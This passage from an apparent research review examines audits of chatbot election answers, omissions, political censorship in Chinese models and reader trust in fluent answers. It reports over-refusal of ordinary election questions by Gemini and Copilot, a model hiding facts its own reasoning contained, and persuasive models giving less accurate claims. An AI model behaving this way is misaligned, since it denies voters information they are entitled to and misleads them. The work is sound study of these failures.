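The models did badly on questions about the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, a party founded only that January. They invented names for it and wrote plausible answers based on very little information. For some candidates, they merged the biographies of several people with the same name. New parties and minor candidates are underrepresented contexts, even in a country as well documented as Germany.

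### Why the error rates range from zero to half

The table lists the main audits of chatbots' answers about US elections by date. It includes an audit by States United, which found no false claims in its main round of tests.

| Audit | Date | Systems | Questions | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | Published February 2024 | Five models through developer interfaces | Voting and election claims | Most testers call the answer inaccurate | About half |
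| States United | Fall 2025 and winter 2026 | Several AI platforms | Elections and voting, nearly 1,000 answers | A false claim | 0% |
| Forum AI, as reported by Bloomberg Law | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | News questions, including elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of election answers |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models, five through developer interfaces, search available, one run | Voting rules in ten states with changing or disputed rules | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish |
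| Innovating for the Public Good, as reported by Gardner | October 2026 | Seven platforms, including Google's search summaries | Popular searches about 63 close races | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% on voting procedures |
| Voter-guide review, as reported by Wilkins | Reported November 2026 | Leading chatbots | 3,000 complete voter guides | Wrong basic information | Up to 48% |

Much of the range in reported error rates comes from how an error is defined. In De la Fuente's audit, the error rate for 900 ordinary English answers is 6% if only inaccurate answers count, 12% if outdated ones count too, and 29% if incomplete ones are also included. Under the broadest definition, the rate in Spanish is 45%. Accurate reports of this one audit could therefore give error rates as low as 6% or as high as 45%.

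Counting answers with at least one error also penalizes long answers. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's claims are correct and errors occur independently. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty claims has about a 33% chance. A chatbot could lower its error rate by giving shorter answers, but they would leave out more information.

Refusals can distort the rates in a similar way. If a chatbot declines 32 of 100 questions and gets 7 wrong, its error rate is 7% of all questions but about 10% of those it answered. Developers' policies on refusals also change between audits. Nix (2026) reports in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms. An audit run before such a change measures a chatbot that refuses more often than the one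 voters use afterward.

An audit's results depend just as much on its questions. A team that asks only when Election Day is will find fewer errors than one that asks how to fix a mismatched signature in Arizona. Innovating for the Public Good asked the questions people search for most often, about races with heavy press coverage, while de la Fuente's team looked for difficult rules to ask about, so neither set represents all voters' questions.

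Most people use chatbots through an app or website, but researchers often send questions through a developer interface (API) because it is faster, and the two can behave differently. AlgorithmWatch found that Google's safeguards for election questions did not apply to Gemini's API, where its answers had a very high error rate. An API audit can therefore make a chatbot look worse than the version voters see. Such an audit could also make the chatbot look better, since a researcher can make sure that search is available, while an app may answer without using it.

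Search has changed what audits measure. In early 2024, models answered the AI Democracy Projects' questions from what they had learned in training, so their answers could not reflect rules that changed afterward. When a model can search, an outdated answer is usually due to a retrieval failure.

Most of these audits also provide only a snapshot. A model's wording, and sometimes its answer, varies when someone repeats the question. The German news outlet Correctiv found inconsistent answers from three chatbots in 2024, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. One run can estimate a model's average over hundreds of questions, but it can't show that the model always fails a particular one. If a model gives the correct deadline for Arizona six times in ten, a single run has a 40% chance of recording a failure.

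Repeating an audit throughout an election is expensive but possible. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked models roughly 12,000 questions almost every day and collected some 16 million responses. Researchers can use such a series to distinguish a lasting change in a model from ordinary variation, and to see how long a model takes to pick up a new rule or a candidate's withdrawal. Fortune (2025) quotes co-author Chara Podimata as saying that researchers should run such studies for every future election. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) similarly argue for monitoring so that the public and policymakers can have a say in how AI affects politics.

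### From wrong answers to misled voters

Researchers choose the questions used in audits, and nobody outside the AI companies can see most of what voters ask. De la Fuente's team consulted election officials, and Innovating for the Public Good used search suggestions, but people may write to a chatbot differently from how they type into a search box. Evertune, a marketing firm doing research for a Democratic-aligned public relations company, estimates that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*.

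Some election questions, such as whom to vote for, have no correct answer. Evertune found that none of the systems it tested would name a candidate when asked that question. An audit can record that refusal, but a voter may then ask which candidate is closer to her views, and the answer will depend on what she tells the chatbot.

Answers can also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers studying such differences say it is too early for firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias. Most audits avoid this variation by asking every question in a new conversation with no account or history. This makes the results easier to compare but removes personal details that a chatbot may use in real conversations.

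Longer conversations could make answers better or worse. A voter who gets an incomplete answer can ask a follow-up question and learn about a deadline the model left out, which single-question tests don't record. But a voter who insists that the election was stolen may gradually get the model to agree. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that a model's tendency to agree with its user would lower the refutation rate in longer exchanges, and they describe their 91% rate as a best case.

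An error rate is also weak evidence of how many people lose their votes. Among Arizonans who read the wrong deadline for fixing a signature, only those whose signatures failed to match could be harmed. Some of them would have fixed the problem on the first day, and others would have followed the correct date in a notice from the county. To estimate how many missed the deadline because of a chatbot, a researcher would need to know how many people asked, what they read, what they did next and what they would have done without the answer.

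Without a chatbot, voters would usually use a search engine, and they make mistakes with those too. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral. Grading what voters learn from ordinary search results on the same questions would show whether chatbots are an improvement.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information. It found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. This may not hold for voting procedures, where a single wrong date can make someone lose their vote. To find out, researchers would have to follow voters through an election and check whether their ballots counted.

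## Studies of what answers leave out

If a voter asks who is running for governor and a model correctly names four of the five candidates, the voter can't tell from the answer that one is missing. A grader who checks the answer line by line won't find a mistake either. To notice the omission, the grader needs a separate list of what a full answer contains, and someone has to decide what belongs on it.

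### Why graders miss gaps

Researchers often use language models to grade answers, but models are much worse at finding missing facts than wrong ones. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a text. They did poorly, especially when less was missing. They did much better with a marker at each gap, perhaps because a model otherwise has no words there to examine.

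Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness with medical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single flaw and had models rate both. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at ranking the flawed note lower when a fact had been added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians caught missing facts about as often as wrong ones, so people may not share this weakness.

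Models also have trouble noticing what is missing from a list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that when a list lacked two correct items, model reviewers found them only 10% to 15% of the time. They also proposed about one unneeded addition per complete list.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts established in the consultation, then check the note for each one. Their best version still caught only 37% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes. An audit that relies on a model to find omissions will therefore probably undercount them.

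### Writing the list

To grade an answer about voting by mail in Pennsylvania, a researcher might break the official instructions into five facts: who can apply, when to apply, the secrecy envelope, the signature and the 8 p.m. return deadline. An answer with four of these is 80% complete if every fact counts equally, and incomplete if the grader requires all five. Neither score reflects that a voter who already has her ballot needs the return deadline far more than the rules on who can apply.

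Weighting the facts by importance would help, but graders need written rules to do it consistently. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without such rules, the models agreed barely more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written rules, kappa rose to 0.66, although the second test used different models and different details.

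An expert's own answer isn't always a reliable reference. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Election offices can also leave things out, so de la Fuente's team checked lawsuits and legislation as well as official pages.

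It is harder to settle which facts an answer should include when the question is about a policy or a politician. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a guide to how the selection of facts can slant an answer. An answer may cite only the studies that favor one side, leave out the background needed to understand an event, or dwell on a policy's costs and ignore its benefits. A grader using the guide still has to decide which studies or benefits a fair answer would mention, and graders with different politics may well choose differently.

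### The States United audit

States United, a US nonprofit, checked both accuracy and completeness in two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries.

| | Autumn 2025 | January and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States | Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | Arizona, Michigan, Pennsylvania |
| Questions | How to register, date of the primary, date of the general election | The same three, plus polling places, mail voting, candidates, vote counting and swing states |
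| Responses | 497 | 402 |
| Responses with a factual error | 6.9% for Google, 8.2% for ChatGPT | 0% for both |

The drop in errors is too large to be chance, but the two rounds differed in their states and questions as well as in the age of the systems. Comparing only the three questions and three states that both rounds covered would be fairer. The second round also included at least 79 Google responses that consisted only of links and so could hardly contain a false statement. The systems probably improved, but the figures don't show by how much.

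The researchers marked a response as incomplete if it "did not sufficiently answer the question", for example by leaving out a known candidate. This standard is clear for a list of names but leaves more to the grader's judgment on a question such as how to vote by mail.

States United considers it most important that an answer direct voters to their state's election website. ChatGPT mentioned that site in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. The rates were much higher for questions about the nearest polling place, at 88.2% for ChatGPT and 100% for Google. Neither system could answer those questions without the voter's address, so there was little alternative to referring her to the state. On all other questions, ChatGPT's rate was 33.6%.

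### Why candidate lists fail

Candidate questions produced the most incomplete answers. The table shows the share of written answers that left out at least one declared candidate.

| Office | ChatGPT | Google summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

These percentages come from small numbers of answers. The published breakdowns by platform and by state are consistent with 18 ChatGPT answers about governors, 16 of them incomplete. If that count is right, ChatGPT clearly gave incomplete lists more often than not, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%.

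Arizona's race for governor had at least nine declared candidates, and every answer about it was incomplete, compared with 77.8% of answers in Michigan and 44.4% in Pennsylvania. The more candidates a race has, the more likely an answer is to leave one out. If a system has a 90% chance of including each candidate, independently of the others, it will leave someone out 19% of the time when there are two candidates and 61% of the time when there are nine. An answer that names eight of Arizona's nine candidates also gets the same grade as one that names two, so the 88.9% figure doesn't show how many names were missing.

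In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United says that the chatbots tend to name a Republican and a Democrat and leave out third-party candidates, so "the voter thinks these are the [only] two people running". These omissions are probably not random, because fewer pages mention minor candidates and a model can easily miss their names when it summarizes news coverage.

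Candidates were also still entering the races during the second round, so an accurate page could be out of date within days. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions, averaging more than five Wikipedia links per answer about a governor's race. Almost none of either system's answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site.

Graders must also decide who counts as a candidate for the reference list. A person can announce a campaign and never file the paperwork, or file and fail to qualify for the ballot. A grader who counts everyone who has declared will mark more answers incomplete than one who counts only the people on the official ballot.

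An AI system could look up the state's filing records each time someone asks about candidates, and States United recommends that companies connect their systems to official candidate data. So States United seems too pessimistic when it calls the failure structural on the grounds that AI systems don't track filings continuously.

### Google's switch to links

Around February 2, 2026, partway through the second round, Google began answering many election questions with a list of links and no written summary. The average response fell from 224.5 words to nine, while the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Summaries returned on some later dates and then disappeared again. In spot checks, Google still wrote summaries for questions on other subjects.

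States United counted none of the links-only responses as directing voters to a state election site, because no text recommended one. That 0% is misleading, because links-only responses in private browsing sessions contained an average of 1.6 links to government sites in the state category. A voter could still reach an official page but had to work out which of nearly ten links to trust.

The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed. Its answer included accuracy and publishers' concerns, and also described the new format as a way to make AI search more profitable. The answer is weak evidence of the company's motives, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to any record of the decision.

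The switch also kept States United from testing personalization. It had set up a Google account with a history of visiting sites that question election results, but all 79 responses the account received came after the switch and contained only links, so the researchers couldn't tell whether that history would have affected a written answer.

### Which parties get named

A question such as "What is the best European party?" has no official list of names that an answer should include. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) compared the parties that systems named with three possible standards: polls, previous election results and news coverage. The study tested four search engines, plus ChatGPT and Copilot, before the June 2024 European Parliament election and the US presidential election that November.

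In the European test, Google's results overrepresented the radical right by a wide margin relative to all of these standards. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in polls, 32 above its previous election results and 17 above its share of news coverage. ChatGPT also overrepresented the radical right relative to polls and past election results, but not relative to news coverage. ChatGPT and Copilot overrepresented Green parties relative to most of these standards.

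Whether ChatGPT unfairly left out the other parties depends on the standard used to judge it. News coverage may explain why it named the radical right so often, but coverage isn't necessarily the right guide to which parties a voter should hear about. The study also counted every mention equally, whether it was a warning about a party or a recommendation.

The chatbot results are much less certain than those for search engines, because they come from only 128 answers in Europe and 77 in the US. Damião and colleagues also limited the European analysis to parties that already had seats in the Parliament, so it can't show whether chatbots leave out new parties, which they are most likely to lack information about.

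A chatbot's answer can leave out what makes a party distinctive. In the *Polistemics* tests, Peters and colleagues found that models toned down parties' language, most of all for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and least for the center-left Social Democrats. The AfD's score improved more than any other party's when the researchers removed the party labels, which suggests that the name partly influenced the models' output. A voter who reads a toned-down summary could think the parties are closer together than they are.

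### Accusations and achievements

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured omissions on a much larger scale in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They analyzed answers from 14 model setups from the US, China, Russia, France and Israel. Researchers had asked each setup to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, using every official UN language it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian or Spanish). This produced 156,486 answers. The models are now about two years old.

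Noels and colleagues distinguish refusals, which they call hard censorship, from silent omissions, which they call soft censorship. An answer about Joseph Stalin that never mentions accusations of genocide would be soft censorship, as would an answer about Edward Snowden that leaves out his influence on privacy rules. The researchers use the word "censorship" even when nobody intended the omission.

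The researchers had no official list of what each answer should say, so they built one from the models' own answers. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check each answer for credit given to the person or accusations against them under a fixed set of headings, covering human rights, the UN's development goals and crimes such as genocide and corruption. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description made the same point about a person, the researchers expected every model to make it and counted leaving it out as soft censorship.

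This method can't detect omissions that many models share. If all 14 setups give a valid answer, an accusation counts as expected only if at least 12 mention it. If three leave it out, it isn't expected, so the omission doesn't count against them. A point also isn't necessarily important or fair because most models mention it. Most of the models are Western, and the team acknowledges that this may exaggerate omissions by the others.

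Overall, 3.3% of answers were refusals, but the rate varied widely. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, but by language they refused most often in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often overall, particularly about people from the US and other developed countries.

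Some of these refusals were harmless. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini pointed out that the name belongs to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the grading model classified the answer as a refusal.

The omission results are less clear. In one group of developed countries, 310 figures had at least one expected accusation of a crime, and GPT-4o's English answers left out at least one such accusation for 9% of them. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to have higher omission rates than the other models. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out expected points about them. However, the models agreed on an accusation or achievement related to crime for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures, so a difference of one or two people changes the omission rate a lot.

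### Censorship, chance or selection

Much of what Noels and colleagues call soft censorship by Claude, YandexGPT and Wenxiaoyan may be due to short answers, since any short biography leaves out most of a person's life. These three models wrote the shortest answers, on average 35% to 40% as long as DeepSeek's, and the study did not adjust for length.

A model may also omit a fact by chance, so repeating the question would show whether the omission is consistent. Asking every model for the same length would reduce the effect of brevity, and asking directly about the missing fact would show whether the model can supply it. If a model reliably gives the fact when asked, but leaves it out of the person's biography while including similar facts in other people's, the ordinary need to choose among facts becomes a less convincing explanation. Even this wouldn't prove that anyone intended the omission,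 because it could come from one-sided training text, such as the state media discussed earlier.

A model's written reasoning can offer more direct evidence. In early 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). The service returned an error or a blank for 12 topics. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. The model clearly had something to write about these 72 topics, so ignorance doesn't explain what its answers left out.

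None of the 20 uncensored topics in the comparison set produced this result, but that set is small. Even if the true rate there were also 11%, the researchers would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases.

A company can also remove an answer after the model has written it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded the data passing between five Chinese chatbots and a user's computer in March 2025. They found filters that acted on questions, search results and answers. In some cases, a nearly complete answer reached the computer before the service replaced it with an error message. Such a replacement is much stronger evidence of deliberate suppression than a fact missing from a short biography.

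### Political questions to Chinese models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released in 2023 or used in 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 3%.

Some answers avoided the subject without refusing. One Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship, wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

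The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain the gap on more sensitive ones. Chinese models also refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu think China's content rules are an important cause, but caution that their comparison doesn't prove it.

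The refusal rate also depends heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused only 2.7% of the time in a Chinese-language test based on Wikipedia articles, most of which were not about sensitive Chinese topics.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a better-controlled design. Its requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

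| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. Only the place changed, so it must account for the difference. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, but the pattern is much stronger in the Chinese companies' models. These were requests for help, and the models might refuse factual questions less often.

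The Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. For instance, they pointed the user to official channels without openly refusing. An audit that counts only refusals would therefore miss many cases in which a Chinese speaker got no help.

### Election refusals in 2024

Companies outside China have also blocked political answers, usually to avoid giving voters wrong information. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about the 2024 European and US elections. They tested Microsoft's Copilot in ten languages, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in five.

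Gemini answered only 2% of the election questions, while ChatGPT answered most of them. Copilot blocked 93% of questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. The number of speakers doesn't fully explain these differences, since Copilot blocked more questions in Polish than in German.

Three months later, the team repeated part of the test in four languages. Copilot now blocked about 30% of questions in each. The gap between languages had narrowed mainly because blocking had fallen from 90% in English and 80% in Polish. The researchers found the change by chance and could find little public explanation for it. The leading chatbots' policies have changed again since then.

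### When refusing helps the voter

Stanusch and colleagues argue that chatbots should consistently refuse election questions unless companies have other effective safeguards. One of ChatGPT's answers supports their concern by wrongly stating that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory. A refusal can't give a voter a wrong deadline, and she at least knows that she needs to look elsewhere. An answer that leaves out the deadline gives her no such warning.

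But the study measured how often the chatbots refused to answer and didn't measure how often their answers were right. It rates Copilot's blocking as better in English than in Dutch or German, even though English speakers got almost no answers. If most of the blocked answers would have been correct, many voters lost useful information.

Refusing to answer helps a voter only if she is likely to find a better answer elsewhere. In the 2026 audit of ten states, GPT-5.5 usually gave complete answers in English, while Meta's Muse Spark usually did not in Spanish, so the case for refusal is much stronger for Muse Spark in Spanish. In 2024, Copilot blocked the most questions in English, the language that models usually handle best, so its policy may have been the opposite of what would help voters.

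Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a sensitive subject may ask a chatbot about it only to test it, while others ask because they want basic facts. Those who want basic facts lose more when the chatbot refuses, and they are less likely to notice when it leaves something out.

A chatbot can also answer the question and link to the election office. States United recommends a direct link in every election answer, and Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar case to CyberScoop. Claude displays a banner next to election answers that sends users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. The banner is separate from the answer, so it appears even if the answer doesn't mention an official source. The audit did not test how many voters follow such links, but a link adds very little for the reader to read.

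A link to a government source is a poor substitute for an answer when the question is about that government's conduct. A Chinese user who asks about censorship and gets the government's description of its internet policy still doesn't have the facts she asked for.

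## Experiments on how readers judge fluent answers

A wrong answer misleads voters only if they believe it. The statistical theory gives no reason to expect a model to write worse when it is wrong, and Forum AI reported that the most polished answers were the most likely to contain hidden mistakes. Readers therefore have to tell correct answers from incorrect ones when both are well written, and experiments so far suggest they do this only slightly better than chance.

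### Ease of reading and belief

People are somewhat more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in, an effect psychologists attribute to processing fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this by showing 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in clear blue or red and others in fainter colors such as yellow. The students judged the faint statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the clear ones more often. A common explanation, described in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth. This would also explain why they tend to believe statements they have seen before.

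The effect of color contrast on belief was small and may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them.

Nearly everything a chatbot writes is easy to read, so even a strong fluency effect would raise belief in right and wrong answers alike and would not help readers tell them apart. Experiments with real model answers are better evidence of how readers judge them.

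### Readers' confidence and the model's own

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The 301 participants were native English speakers living in the US, and each judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o mini.

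In the first experiment, 122 people read each question with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. The table's results for explanations worded to match the model's confidence come from a second experiment.

| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
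|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.11 | 0.69 |

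Readers were much worse calibrated than the models on the exam questions, mainly because they were overconfident, and only slightly worse on the trivia questions. But in all three tests, readers of ordinary explanations ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Ranking answers by the models' own confidence put the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time.

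The ranking result is more informative, because the choice of questions probably made readers look more overconfident than they usually are. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were chosen from. A reader who expected the model to perform as well as usual would have been overconfident in this test.

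Readers' own knowledge didn't help much. They also answered the exam questions themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's answer. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has committed to an answer may also continue with whatever text best supports it. The study did not test either reason.

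### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that the models wrote when told to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers understood these cues and were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure".

The explanations also came in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers trusted longer explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

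The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model sounded unsure only when its confidence was low. They did this by keeping only the existing ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, not by running a separate test. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at ranking answers for all three models.

The true improvement is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the team chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average improvement across all the cutoffs they tried is a little over half the figure in the table. The direction of the result is more certain, because a further experiment with 81 people and differently written explanations produced similar results.

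Matched wording did not improve readers' own answers. They could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. A voter who doubts the deadline a chatbot gives her can call the county or check its website, so a well-placed hedge could help her more than it helped these participants.

### The same hedge in different languages

A hedge that makes an English speaker cautious may have less effect in another language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested this in two steps. First, the researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models about 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The instructions included sample answers with phrases such as "I think", because models rarely express confidence unprompted.

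Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Its overall error rates in those two languages were about 19% and 24%, so its strongly worded answers were somewhat more reliable than its answers overall. The Llama models were about as accurate when they sounded sure as when they hedged, and 49% of the smaller model's strongly worded answers were wrong.

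For the second step, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English, each shown with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies with strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

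GPT-4o hedged much more often in Japanese than in English, but people who took hedges seriously in English tended to discount them in Japanese and rely on the answer anyway. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as a matter of style. A developer who tested a chatbot's cautious wording only in English could easily overestimate how well it works in other languages.

To estimate the overall risk, the researchers multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strong openings that people relied on. For GPT-4o this gives 0.11 × 0.66, or about 7%, in English and 0.15 × 0.79, or about 12%, in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people would rely on right and wrong answers equally often. The researchers could not check this because participants never saw the answers themselves.

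These models date from 2024, and newer ones may word their answers differently. None of the exam questions came from the sections on US government and politics or on foreign policy. All five languages have plenty of text online, so the results do not show how people read hedges in Yoruba or Wolof.

### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

On political issues, a reader may also take the number of facts in an answer as a sign that it is sound. The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues in three studies. Most participants discussed an issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

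The researchers randomly assigned the models different ways to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

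The same instruction made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The table shows the share of their claims that the grader rated accurate.

| Model | Told to use facts and evidence | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

Across all models and conditions, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. Two versions of GPT-4o also showed the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% per conversation. But training models with downloadable weights to imitate successful conversations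 made their claims more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that errors are a by-product of packing in more claims. Readers may not be especially drawn to false claims, but the experiment gives little evidence that such claims put them off either.

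Having people grade all 466,769 claims would have been too expensive, so the team used models. GPT-4o picked out the checkable claims, and a version with web search rated each from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counted as accurate. To test the method, the team had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the messages. Their average ratings correlated strongly with the model's (0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear match).

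The correlation shows that the model and the fact-checkers ranked the messages similarly, but they may have disagreed on the overall level of accuracy, because a grader that added ten points to every message would have the same correlation. The 198 messages also came from a single version of GPT-4o, and the team chose them to range from inaccurate to accurate, which tends to raise a correlation. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the 81% figure. That figure is also not an estimate for ordinary use, where a chatbot is not instructed to win an argument.

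### Fact-checks that mislead

An earlier study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), directly tested whether AI answers helped people tell true news from false. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. Some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, and others could choose whether to see it. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

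The researchers measured belief discernment as the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones has a discernment of 35 points. Someone who believes all of the headlines or none of them scores zero.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false and was unsure about 13. Seeing these assessments did not improve readers' discernment between true and false headlines. Estimated discernment fell by 4.5 points, though this could be due to chance.

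The average doesn't show two harmful effects. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it was unsure about them. The first figure comes from only four headlines and the second from only two, so other headlines might give quite different results.

The second effect is compatible with Steyvers's finding that hedges lower readers' trust in a model's answer. In the headline experiment, the model's reply that a story was possible may have made a doubtful claim seem more plausible. Uncertain wording may move readers toward the middle of the scale, which helps only if they were too sure of a wrong judgment.

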